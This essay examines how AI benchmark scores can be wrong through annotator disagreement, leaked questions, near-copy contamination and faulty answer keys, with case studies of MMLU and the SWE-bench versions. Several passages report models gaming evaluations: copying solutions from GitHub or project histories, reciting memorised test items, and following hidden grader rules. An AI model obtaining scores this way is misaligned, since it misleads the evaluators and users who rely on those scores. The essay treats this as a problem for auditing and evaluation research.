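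In a second experiment, raters disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 when they compared single words to 0.41 for whole sentences and 0.56 for a paragraph and a sentence. Longer texts are more tiring to read, which may explain some of the increase. The split into camps was also clearer with sentences than with single words, and tiredness is a less likely explanation for that.

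These results rule out purely random error, but they don't show that both camps are right. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, and others say 5, which is correct. A new group of raters would split in much the same way. The 10-cent answer is a systematic error, which repeats from one sample to the next as reliably as a real difference of opinion.

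Plank distinguishes "human label variation", which occurs because an item is ambiguous, people judge it differently, or several answers are correct, from "error", such as a lapse of attention. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because the latter suggests that only one side can be right. She asks researchers to publish every annotator's labels so that others can look for both variation and error. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025, put the case more strongly, calling it a "positivistic fallacy" to treat disagreement as technical noise. But researchers cannot separate variation from error by counting votes, since either can produce a three-to-two split.

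### Asking for reasons

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate mistaken labels from real disagreement by asking annotators for their reasons. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences, chosen from a collection in which people were known to disagree, according to whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false or did neither. They could give more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each, which produced 1,933 labels with reasons. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each reason made sense for its label, without being told which reasons were their own or who had written the others.

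Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error for a pair if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own reason. If at least one still did, they kept the label, even if they also kept a conflicting one. In one pair, the first sentence said that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece for preprinted inserts, and the second said that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators had answered "neither" because the text gives only a minimum price, and both still accepted that reason. Another had answered "false" because the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. She later rejected that reason, so "false" counted as an error for this pair.

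Two of her three colleagues, however, accepted the reason she had rejected and judged her label legitimate. Across the whole dataset, though, colleagues were stricter than the annotators were with themselves. The annotators judged at least one label to be an error in 37.6 percent of the pairs, and their colleagues did so in 51.6 percent. A good deal of variation remained either way, with an average of 1.5 labels left per pair by the annotators' own judgement and 1.28 by their colleagues'.

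Three annotators judging the reasons for labels also identified errors at least as well as 100 crowd workers choosing labels. Each of these pairs already had labels from the 100 workers. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how few of those workers had chosen them, 35 of the 100 most suspicious were errors. When they ranked them by how few of the other three annotators' judgements supported the reasons, 47 were. The comparison somewhat favours the annotators, who had all read the same reasons before judging their own.

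The definition still depends on how willing people are to admit a mistake. An annotator who marks 112 as right and stands by her reasoning a month later has made no error by this standard. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analysed the VariErr data and found large differences between the four annotators in how often they rejected their own labels. Its estimates imply that a typical annotator rejects about 7 percent of her own labels, while one who is a standard deviation more self-critical rejects 21 percent and one who is a standard deviation less self-critical rejects 2 percent.

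Chew and colleagues adapt the kind of model that test theorists use, in which a label depends on the item's true class, its difficulty, the annotator's habits and passing lapses. They then compare two ideas of truth:

- one truth for each item, shared by everyone
- a truth for each annotator, made up of the shared one and a stable difference in how that person reads the item

The first analysis counted any departure from the consensus as an error, and ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error. Some of that association was inevitable because ambiguous items were identified partly from the pattern of labels. The second analysis counted a label as an error if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, and the odds of an error were about a third lower for ambiguous items. Both analyses used the same annotators, sentences and labels, so whether ambiguity appeared to make labelling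 worse or better depended on the definition of an error.

Chew and colleagues also tested whether the data fit a single truth or individual truths better. If everyone is aiming at one truth, most of the variation in whether people accept a reason should come from the items, since some are hard for everybody. But differences between the annotators judging the reasons accounted for slightly more of the variation than differences between items, and some pairs of annotators accepted each other's reasons more often than their general habits would predict. Chew and colleagues interpret this as evidence for individual truths. The evidence is modest because there were only four annotators, and the researchers point out that two people may agree because they share a rule of thumb or had the same training.

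### Scoring against a distribution of opinions

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski proposed judging models by how well they predict the whole spread of people's answers. One way to do this is cross-entropy, a penalty for putting probability in the wrong places. Suppose 60 of 100 raters call a comment offensive, and a model gives it a probability q of being offensive. The penalty is:

−(0.6 ln q + 0.4 ln(1 − q))

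The penalty is smallest, at 0.67, when q is 0.6. A model that is 90 percent sure of "offensive" gets a penalty of 0.98, although both it and a model that is 60 percent sure would be marked correct against a single gold label of "offensive". When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested BERT, a language model of that time, its probabilities matched the spread of human answers badly. It sometimes put nearly all its probability on one answer when people were split, and spread its probability across several answers when they agreed.

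Chew and colleagues would use such scores only where the correct label seems to differ between annotators, and would keep a single label where it is the same for all of them. Högberg and colleagues suggest building several sets of labels for the same task and comparing how well models perform on each. Both proposals show how much a result depends on one set of choices, but neither determines which set is right.

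For an arithmetic problem, replacing the label with a distribution of people's answers makes the scoring worse. If 60 of 100 people thought that 17 times 6 was 112 and the rest said 102, a model would score best by giving 112 a probability of 60 percent. Model A, which is certain of 102, would get an infinite penalty.

For offensiveness, a distribution of ratings can improve on a single label if its makers say whose opinions it is meant to represent. The share of British adults who would find a comment offensive has a true value, and a survey's estimate of it can be wrong. With 100 randomly chosen raters, a result of 60 percent has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the raters are all paid workers on one website, they may differ from other people, and recruiting more of the same workers wouldn't correct for that. Some raters may also have misread the comment or clicked without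 reading it. These are ordinary measurement errors, because the raters' answers are used to estimate the opinions of a larger population.

If the makers instead define offensiveness as the spread of answers their 100 raters gave, the definition is still operational, but it produces a percentage rather than a word. They could not say that the raters were unrepresentative, because the definition does not treat them as a sample of any larger group.

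Even a perfect survey measures only what people find offensive, not whether they are right. A panel in 1950 might have judged a racist joke acceptable by 90 votes to 10. Some people, perhaps including Aroyo and Welty, would say that the joke was acceptable then and is offensive now. Others would say that the 90 were wrong and that the votes accurately recorded a mistaken opinion.

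## Leaked questions and teaching to the test

Even with a perfect answer key, a benchmark can overstate what a model can do if the model has already seen the questions. Schools faced this problem long before AI developers did. In 1976 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts what it was supposed to monitor. He applied this principle, now called Campbell's law, to achievement tests. He thought they could be a good guide to what pupils know when teaching is normal, but not once teachers aim at the scores.

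### Score inflation in schools

Daniel Koretz, an education researcher, points out that a test covers only a small sample of the domain it is meant to measure. Suppose a vocabulary test asks for the meanings of 40 words, chosen at random from a list of 20,000. A pupil who knows half the list should get about 20 right. If her teacher finds out which words are on the test and teaches her the ones she is missing, she will score 40, but she will know only 50.1 percent of the list, up from 50 percent. She has learned those 20 words, so her score is inflated only as an estimate of how much of the list she knows.

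*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) looked for score inflation among third-graders in a large, poor urban school district in the United States. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, which the researchers called Test C. It then switched to a similar one, Test B, and published each school's results. Scores were in grade equivalents, and an average third-grader would have scored 3.7 at the time of year the district tested.

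In mathematics, the typical school scored 4.25 in 1986, fell to 3.7 when the new test arrived, and returned to 4.3 by 1990. That year the researchers gave the old Test C to 840 pupils, and the typical school scored 3.8, about four months of schooling lower than in 1986. The ethnic make-up of the schools had changed too little on average to explain the fall.

About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990. Their median percentiles, which rank them against pupils nationally, were:

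| | Test B (prepared for) | Test C (unfamiliar) | Gap in months of schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 51 | 7 |
| Vocabulary | 48 | 35 | 2 |
| Reading | 42 | 38 | 0 |

Lack of effort is unlikely to explain why the pupils did worse on Test C, even though that test didn't count. To check this, the researchers gave another group a parallel form of Test B, with different questions in the same style. In mathematics these pupils reached the 78th percentile on both forms. The result also suggests that teachers had not simply taught the answers to particular questions.

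The researchers then wrote a test that covered the same mathematics as Test B but used other kinds of questions, such as open-ended ones. Some of the new questions were harder, so the researchers first worked out which scores on the two tests were equivalent, using two other districts where pupils had not been preparing for Test B. Even after this adjustment, pupils in the original district scored 15 percentile points lower on the new test than on Test B.

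Koretz and colleagues concluded that teachers were concentrating on content specific to Test B. That is a reasonable inference from the mathematics scores, but the reading results were mixed. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, which criticises this line of research, calls the evidence for score inflation "less than abundant" and points out that the study does not identify the district or its tests. The researchers had promised the district confidentiality, so nobody else can check the results there.

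On the strict operationalist view, no score was inflated, because each test defines its own quantity. Koretz and colleagues doubted that many citizens are interested in "mathematics as tested by Test B but not Test C".

### Memorised questions

Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the web, so their training data can include benchmark questions by accident. The simplest check is to search that data for long strings of words that also appear in the benchmark. Outsiders usually can't do this because most developers don't publish their data.

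*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test for leaked questions that requires only the model. The researchers gave four base models (models not yet trained to be assistants) a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then let them continue writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions and answers from the same benchmark that were not in its input, and reproduced a misspelling, "examble". Counting only complete matches of question and answer, the researchers found that it could recite 80 percent of the GSM8K test questions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited less than 1 percent.

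A match of this kind is strong evidence of a leak, but a model can have memorised a question without reciting it. Other methods check whether a model assigns a suspiciously high probability to the exact wording of a question. According to *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), such tests can be unreliable for a single question, so researchers combine weak signals from a set of questions and compare them with a set the model has not seen. Another method, CoDeC, gives a model more examples from the same benchmark. These usually raise the model's confidence if the benchmark is new to it, but may lower its confidence if it has memorised the questions.

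Leaked questions don't always raise a score. For *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers put each benchmark question into the training data four times, and the effect on scores shrank as training continued. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) therefore counts prior access as contamination only if it lets a model reach its score through something other than the ability its developers claim.

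### Near copies and practice at the task

Removing exact copies leaves other versions of the same questions in the data, such as paraphrases and translations. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for differently worded tasks that would teach a model how to solve a benchmark question. A program first picked out passages with similar meanings, and a language model then judged whether each was the same task. They found at least one near copy of every question in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5 percent of the near copies.

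They also trained Olmo 3 on near copies of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Its accuracy rose from 66 percent to between 86 and 88 percent, and it rose just as much on the other half, even though the model wasn't trained on copies of those questions. Its accuracy didn't improve on a different set of detective puzzles, but this is weak evidence because it was barely above chance on those puzzles before the training.

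In a more realistic experiment, the researchers mixed a smaller proportion of near copies into ordinary training data. They made four near copies of each of 125 questions, which together made up 5 percent of the 10,000 training examples. This still raised accuracy on the unseen half by 10 to 11 points compared with training on clean data.

The MuSR result resembles the one from the parallel form of Test B. In both cases, new questions in the same style did not reveal inflation, because practice had raised scores on questions in that style generally. Evaluators need a different test of the same subject to detect this inflation, as Spiesberger and colleagues recommend.

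A model can also practise a type of task without seeing any version of the test questions, so searching for leaked questions would not detect this. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) argues that such practice makes comparisons between models misleading, although it is not malpractice. Newer models seemed to make better use of computing power than older ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. After the researchers gave all the models the same additional practice at the task, the newer models did no better than older ones that had used as much computing power.

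### Tests with fresh questions

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, created a new version of GSM8K to see how much of models' scores came from familiarity with the original. They paid people to write roughly 1,200 similar problems, called GSM1k, without help from a language model. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. Other people solved about four problems in 15 minutes from either set.

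The first version of the paper reported that models scored up to 13 points lower on the new problems. The revised version reduced this figure to 8 points. Several families of models did consistently worse on GSM1k, but the strongest models of the time, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. These models may still have memorised questions, but a model that can solve 95 percent of new problems can gain at most 5 points from a leak.

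Models that assigned a higher probability to the wording of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, though the correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large drop gave the questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K questions in their training data and showed almost no drop. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a drop could also occur because the new problems are harder in some way nobody matched, or because a model has adapted to the style of the old ones.

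Newer models show larger drops on harder tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two models on 89 programming tasks and on altered versions with different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8 percent to 62.5, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8 to 68.0. Here too, the altered tasks might be harder. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output also seemed to reflect rules that appeared only in a hidden grading program. When asked to list its instructions for harmonising a tune in the style of Bach, it included the four vocal ranges the program checked, though its instructions had not mentioned any. Those ranges might have come from a harmony textbook. An earlier audit found stronger evidence of leakage in the related model Kimi K3.1, which continued to follow a hidden rule after someone had edited the task to contradict it.

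Altering a question can also change its right answer. In 2024, researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to word problems, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9 percent to 63.0 percent. In a 2026 repeat with newly written remarks, accuracy at first fell by a similar amount. But many of the new remarks could reasonably affect the answer, such as one saying that officials had later counted three of a basketball player's shots as two points each instead of three. Without those remarks, accuracy fell by no more than 2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

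Angulo and colleagues propose that evaluators decide before scoring which changes to a question, such as new names or numbers, leave the ability being tested the same, and that they report scores on both the original and the altered questions. Deciding this in advance is a good safeguard against choosing changes to suit the result.

### Ability as an average over a domain

The operationalist has a good reply to all this. She can define arithmetic ability as the average score a model would get over a whole domain of questions, say a million of them, instead of its score on one benchmark:

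ability = (sum of the model's chances of scoring on each question) / (number of questions)

Her definition still consists of questions and a scoring rule, but a 100-question benchmark now only estimates the model's score on the whole domain, and the estimate can be wrong. If the questions are a random sample, the error is random and shrinks as the sample grows. Leaked questions are a biased sample, because the model does better on them than on the rest of the domain.

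With a corrected key, model B scored 100 on the leaked benchmark and 40 on new sums. If the domain contains the 100 leaked questions and 999,900 others like the new ones, its ability is:

(100 × 1 + 999,900 × 0.4) / 1,000,000 = 40.006 percent

So the benchmark overstated B's ability by about 60 points, and the operationalist can say so without mentioning anything hidden inside the model. Test theorists' true score could not reveal this error, because it is an average over repeated runs of the same questions.

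The domain average also helps in interpreting the GSM8K score of ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which was originally 91.2 percent. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recalculated the score by marking every question the model could recite as wrong, which lowered it to 17.2 percent. The paper describes this measure as conservative, and it is far too low as an estimate of ability, since a model may be able to solve a question it can also recite. Leaving out the recited questions gives a better estimate. The model got about 86 percent of the remaining questions right (17.2 points out of a possible 19.9), compared with 92 percent of the ones it could recite. Even 86 percent may be too high, because the model may have memorised some questions that it didn't recite. Across all 20 benchmarks, marking recited questions wrong moved ERNIE from first to last among the four models, but that does not show that it was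 the weakest.

Fresh questions do less for model A. Suppose whoever writes the questions makes mistakes in 5 percent of the answers throughout the domain, and B gets 40 percent of new sums right whether or not their stored answers are correct. If B never matches a wrong answer by accident, the scores are:

| | Original benchmark, faulty key | Fresh questions, equally faulty keys | Fresh questions, correct keys |
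|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| Model B | 100 | 38 | 40 |

The models rank in the right order on the fresh questions, but A still scores 95 even though it gets every sum right. If the stored answers are part of the scoring rule, A's ability is 95 by definition, because that is its average over the whole domain. Drawing new questions every week would only confirm that average.

Errors of this kind occur in many benchmarks. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of six physics benchmarks that found flaws in all of them, such as wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes. As a result, the benchmarks substantially understated what the models could do. Zhang and colleagues took more care with GSM1k. They had a second person solve each problem without seeing the first answer, and discarded the problem if the two answers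 differed. Only 1,419 of the 2,108 problems passed. The second person may have made some of the mistakes, but without the check the new answer key would probably have contained many wrong answers.

The operationalist can write "arithmetically right" into her scoring rule, as she could for the original benchmark, and A's average is then 100. This works for arithmetic because everyone accepts the same procedure for multiplying. If two experts disagreed about a physics problem, she would also have to specify how to decide between them.

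### Who chooses the domain

The pupils' mathematics scores were accurate if the domain is questions in the style of Test B, since the pupils did equally well on the parallel form, but too high if the domain is third-grade mathematics in general. Similarly, the rise on MuSR counts as a real gain in solving MuSR puzzles, but perhaps not in reasoning.

An operationalist can choose either domain, but she can't reject the narrower one for leaving out part of mathematics. She also has to decide how common each kind of question is. A model that multiplies perfectly but cannot divide would average 90 percent if a tenth of the questions were division and the rest multiplication, but 50 percent if half were division.

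Sometimes the intended use determines which questions belong in the domain and how common each kind is. If a firm wants a model to total next year's invoices, the domain is the sums on those invoices, and no benchmark developer has to choose it. The firm can estimate the model's score from a random sample of recent invoices, as long as someone has worked out the right totals and the business doesn't change much. Parents who want their children to learn mathematics can't specify the domain this way, because nobody knows what the children will need it for.

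Angulo and colleagues describe other ways a model can do better on the questions evaluators have than on the ones they care about. For example, a private genetics benchmark may use published case reports that were in the model's training data. Or evaluators may test whether a model can predict which gene causes a disease after researchers have discovered the gene and the model has learned the answer. Keeping the questions secret doesn't help in either case. A model may give the right answer for every known gene and still be no use for finding new ones.

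### When practice is learning

A learner driver who practises parallel parking because the examiner will ask for it can still park after the test, whereas memorising the turns on the examiner's usual route mostly helps with the test itself. Defenders of high-stakes testing made a similar point to Koretz and colleagues, saying that teaching to the test is desirable if it leads teachers to focus on the broad skills the test covers.

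Memorising can be a good way to learn. There are only 8,100 ways to multiply one two-digit number by another, counting order, and a model could learn every product by heart, as children learn their times tables. Memory is as good as calculation for someone who needs only those products. The difference matters when she asks for 123 times 45, which is not one of the products the model memorised.

One way to tell whether a model learned from practice is to check whether it also improves on questions it didn't practice. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on near copies of half of MBPP, its accuracy rose by 7 points on the other half and from 55 to 67 percent on HumanEval, another programming benchmark. Training on exact copies raised accuracy by almost 17 points on the questions the model had seen, but by only about 2 on the others, and did not improve accuracy on HumanEval. The model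 seems to have learned some programming from the near copies that it could use elsewhere, but mostly answers from the exact copies.

Spiesberger and colleagues consider the objection that this may not matter, since developers might aim to train on every common task and users might not care how far a model's abilities extend beyond those tasks. The researchers accept this goal as valid but want developers to state it openly, because test scores usually imply that a model can handle problems it hasn't trained on. The objection is strongest for routine work such as invoices and much weaker for users with unusual problems.

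Practice can even make a score more accurate. A pupil who has never seen a multiple-choice answer sheet may get a score that understates what she knows, and an hour's practice with one would raise her score without teaching her any mathematics. Koretz and colleagues thought that unfamiliarity partly explained why scores fell when the district introduced Test B. Some of the later rise may therefore have corrected scores that were too low. The published results could not show how much, because they came from only one test.

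## What corrected benchmarks assume

When developers find faults in a benchmark, they often release a corrected version, and the same models get different scores on it. A strict operationalist has to say that the new version measures a new quantity and that the old scores were correct for the old one. But the people who make the corrections talk as if the old scores were mistaken. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, have both been corrected enough to test which description fits.

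### Faulty questions in MMLU

MMLU's makers collected its questions from free online sources with students' help, and left little record of how they did it. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked a sample by hand, which they released as MMLU-Redux. They drew 100 questions at random from each subject, 5,700 in all, and 14 experts reviewed them, consulting the original source where they could find it. The experts asked whether the question and its options were clear, then how many options were right, and then whether the key named the right one. A question could fail in five ways:

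- the question is unclear, as when it mentions an "equation 16" that appears nowhere
- the options are unclear, often because a program split one option into two
- no option is correct
- more than one option is correct
- the key gives the wrong answer

More than 9 percent of the sampled questions had a fault. After adjusting for differences in subject size, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49 percent of all MMLU questions are faulty. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of its 100 sampled questions. The answer key was wrong for about a third of the 100.

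Some faults were easier to establish than others. In Formal Logic, the answer key marked (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C incorrect, although anyone who knows the notation can prove that the two formulas are equivalent. Reviewers agreed perfectly on which Formal Logic questions were faulty, but their agreement on Human Sexuality was only 0.64, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. Two reputable sources gave conflicting answers to a Global Facts question about how corrupt people thought Ethiopia's political parties were in 2013.

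Gema and colleagues then compared ten leading models' scores on all the questions with their scores on only the sound ones, in five subjects with many faulty questions. In Virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth among the ten to a four-way tie for first. The published ranks show a rise from 16th to first, but the 16th place was among more than fifty models and the first place among ten. Only 43 sound questions were left, and the published percentages imply that each of the ten models answered between 37 and 40 of them correctly, so another sample of virology questions could easily have put the models in a different order.

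Removing faulty questions can't explain one of the reported changes, GPT-4's fall from 91 percent to 43 percent in Human Sexuality. Even if GPT-4 had matched the key on every faulty question, at least 84 percent of the questions would have to be faulty to produce that drop, and Virology, the worst subject, had 57 percent. Something else must have differed between the two sets of results. The study is strong evidence that many of MMLU's answers are wrong, but much weaker evidence about which models' scores the errors had lowered.

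Gema and colleagues left the faulty questions out instead of rescoring them with better answers, a choice that can also change how models compare. In the arithmetic benchmark, leaving out the five faulty questions removes the only ones on which models A and B differed, so both score 95 out of 95. Correcting the key instead gives A 100 and B 95, because B memorised the wrong answers.

Faulty questions can help expose memorisation. In Professional Law and Formal Logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, and Gema and colleagues suggested that the answers had been in the models' training data. That is a fair inference where the answer key is wrong. But some law questions are faulty only because they don't specify US law, and a model can match the key on those by applying US law.

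### SWE-bench and its successors

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses problems that people reported in twelve open-source Python projects. A model receives one of these reports and the project's code, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. A program then runs tests that were hidden from the model. Some check that the problem is fixed, and others check that nothing else has broken. These tests serve as the answer key, but the projects' programmers wrote them to check one particular repair.

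In August 2024 OpenAI and SWE-bench's makers released SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of the benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each one. They rated, from 0 to 3, how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject a good solution. A rating of 2 or 3 from any one reviewer excluded the task. One task's tests required a warning with the exact wording that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see. Reviewers flagged the descriptions in 38.3 percent of tasks and the tests in 61.1 percent. The screening excluded 68.3 percent of tasks, which OpenAI thought was probably too many, and 500 of the remaining tasks made up the new version. GPT-4o had solved 16 percent of the original tasks and solved 33.2 percent of these.

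Eighteen months later the company gave the benchmark up. The best score had crept from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) asked whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent:

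- In 35.5 percent, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details that the description didn't mention. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, so a working patch that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide and checked for extra features. One description covered a single problem, while its tests covered three that the programmers had fixed together.
- The other 5.1 percent had miscellaneous faults.

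That makes 82 faulty tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If none of them were solvable as described, the highest legitimate score would be about 84 percent.

OpenAI's other reason was leakage. With some prompting, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of the original patches or descriptions word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that was not in the description, but the model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from a later release of the software. Like model B, GPT-5.2 benefited from a faulty key because it had been exposed to the answers.

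OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* described an audit in which an automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these under the supervision of a researcher, who judged 200 to be broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1 percent). Some tests were too strict, some descriptions left out requirements or misled the model, and some tests checked so little that an incomplete patch could pass.

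The best pass rate on Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If at least 27.4 percent of the tasks were broken, a model that passed 80.3 percent of all tasks must have passed broken ones making up at least 7.7 percent of the benchmark. It might have passed a weak test with a wrong solution, guessed an unstated requirement, or copied the solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' histories.

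In October a team from Scale AI, the company behind Pro, and Reflection AI released a repaired version of the benchmark. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. They also found that one leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. When they blocked the site, it still passed only 237 of those tasks.

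### What the developers take for granted

All this work assumes that a score can be wrong even when everyone has followed the scoring procedure. In 2024 OpenAI described SWE-bench as "systematically underestimating" what models could do, and two years later its stated aim was that "task failures reflect genuine model limitations". Under Bridgman's formula, however, a failure on the test is a limitation by definition.

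The developers also assume that the old and new versions are meant to measure the same ability. Otherwise GPT-4o's 33.2 percent on the new version would not be evidence that its 16 percent on the old one was too low. To test whether the screening had merely removed difficult tasks, OpenAI compared scores within groups of tasks of similar difficulty. In an invented example, a model attempts 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, and the developers then remove either some ordinary hard tasks or some impossible tasks from both groups.

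| | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 30 of 60 (50%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |
| Without 30 ordinary hard tasks | 30 of 60 (50%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 31 of 70 (44%) |
| Without 40 impossible tasks | 30 of 40 (75%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 34 of 60 (57%) |

The total score rises whether the removed tasks were impossible or merely hard, but the success rates within each difficulty group rise only if the removed tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that these rates did rise, most clearly among the easier tasks. The check isn't conclusive, because the groups were based on developers' guesses about how long each task would take, and the excluded tasks may have been the harder ones within each group. Still, the check would be unnecessary if the two versions of the benchmark simply defined two different abilities.

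Finally, the developers assume that people can recognise a fair task without treating the answer key as the authority on it. OpenAI's engineers looked at the tests and the original patch, but they could not use the tests as their standard because they were judging whether those tests were fair. Dan and colleagues explicitly define a valid task as one whose tests accept any program that does what the instruction asks and reject all others. In one task, the tests expected a program to report an application as "Sample", while models that followed the instruction reported "Sample.app". The team added a sentence to the instruction saying that ".app" should be removed. To check a repair like this, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution wrote a program from the new instruction alone. The repaired task went into the benchmark only if that program passed the hidden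 tests.

People also make mistakes when they judge whether a task is fair. The 2024 reviewers, three per task, approved at least 82 tasks that later reviewers rejected, and in July 2026 the counts of broken tasks from two reviews of the same 286 tasks differed by 49. The developers treat these disagreements as mistakes, so in their view the task that required `get_annotation` was already unfair when the 2024 reviewers approved it.

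### Correction or redefinition

An operationalist can instead say that SWE-bench, SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Pro V2 each define their own quantity, and that programmers moved from one to the next because they found the later ones more useful. She can point out that the versions have separate names and that nobody replaces a model's old score with its new one. Dan and colleagues sound like operationalists when they warn that weakening a test to fit an instruction "changes what the benchmark measures". So when an instruction and its tests conflicted, they rewrote the instruction or, if the tests were at fault, discarded the task.

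Their warning makes sense only if a benchmark can be changed without changing what it measures. Many of their repairs were changes of this kind. For example, the grading program for some tasks had been testing a project's entire code, and sometimes ran out of memory before it finished. They made it run only the relevant tests. A strict operationalist would have to say that the repaired benchmark measures a different coding ability, because the procedure changed.

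She does better if she defines the ability as a model's average over a large domain of fair tasks, as she could for leaked questions. Both versions then estimate the same average, and the old version's estimate was worse. But she needs a procedure for deciding which tasks are fair, and the blind check by a second engineer is an obvious candidate. If that engineer misreads an instruction the same way as the programmer who wrote the tests, the task passes the check and she has to call it fair. Dan and colleagues wouldn't call it fair, since they expect people to find more faults in tasks that have passed every check so far.

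In one respect, it is more accurate to say that a corrected benchmark measures a new quantity. Programmers often have to work out what their colleagues want from a short note, and a model that is good at this would have had an advantage on the old, vaguer tasks. If a repair spells out something that a competent programmer would have inferred, the new task demands less than the old one. OpenAI tried to separate ambiguity that someone could resolve by reading the surrounding code from requirements that nobody could infer. Reviewers will disagree about where that line falls, and whether a repair near it counts as a correction depends on what they include in software engineering, a doubt that doesn't arise for an arithmetic question such as 17 times 6.

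Evaluators have also looked for a standard outside the tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of projects used in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches and said whether they would accept them. They would have rejected many patches that passed the tests. Maintainers may care about qualities the task didn't require, such as readable code, so their verdicts aren't a direct measure of the true score. But an evaluator who thought the tests defined the ability would have had no reason to ask them.

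### Changing the test after a rival wins

OpenAI annoyed some people by withdrawing its advice about Pro. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on posts on X, accuses the company of a double standard. Critics said OpenAI had long cited Pro as proof of its models' coding ability, then disowned it just after Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's xAI, overtook GPT-5.5 on it. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* had raised a similar suspicion in February, noting that a leaked benchmark can make rivals look better, which gives a company a reason to retire it.

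Part of this complaint would make sense to a strict operationalist. If a football league changed its rules because the wrong team kept winning, the other teams could fairly object, even though the old rules had not mismeasured anything. Similarly, companies that had prepared for one benchmark could resent a competitor who declared that it no longer counted.

But people also argued about whether Pro's tests were broken, a question that could not arise in a contest whose rules define winning. If the tests reject correct programs, OpenAI's advice in July was sound whatever its motives; otherwise, the audit was an excuse. The accusation of bad faith has force because people expect a company to change a test to make it more accurate, and they suspect OpenAI did it to help its own position.

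The evidence mostly supports the audit. The day after OpenAI recommended Pro in February, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, disputed the advice. The same page includes a report of a separate audit of the whole set, which found that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable, some because the tests demanded particular class names. Scale AI, which had an incentive to defend its own benchmark, repaired or discarded two-thirds of it. However, OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects to this and argues that no leaderboard should appear without a record of how people checked it.

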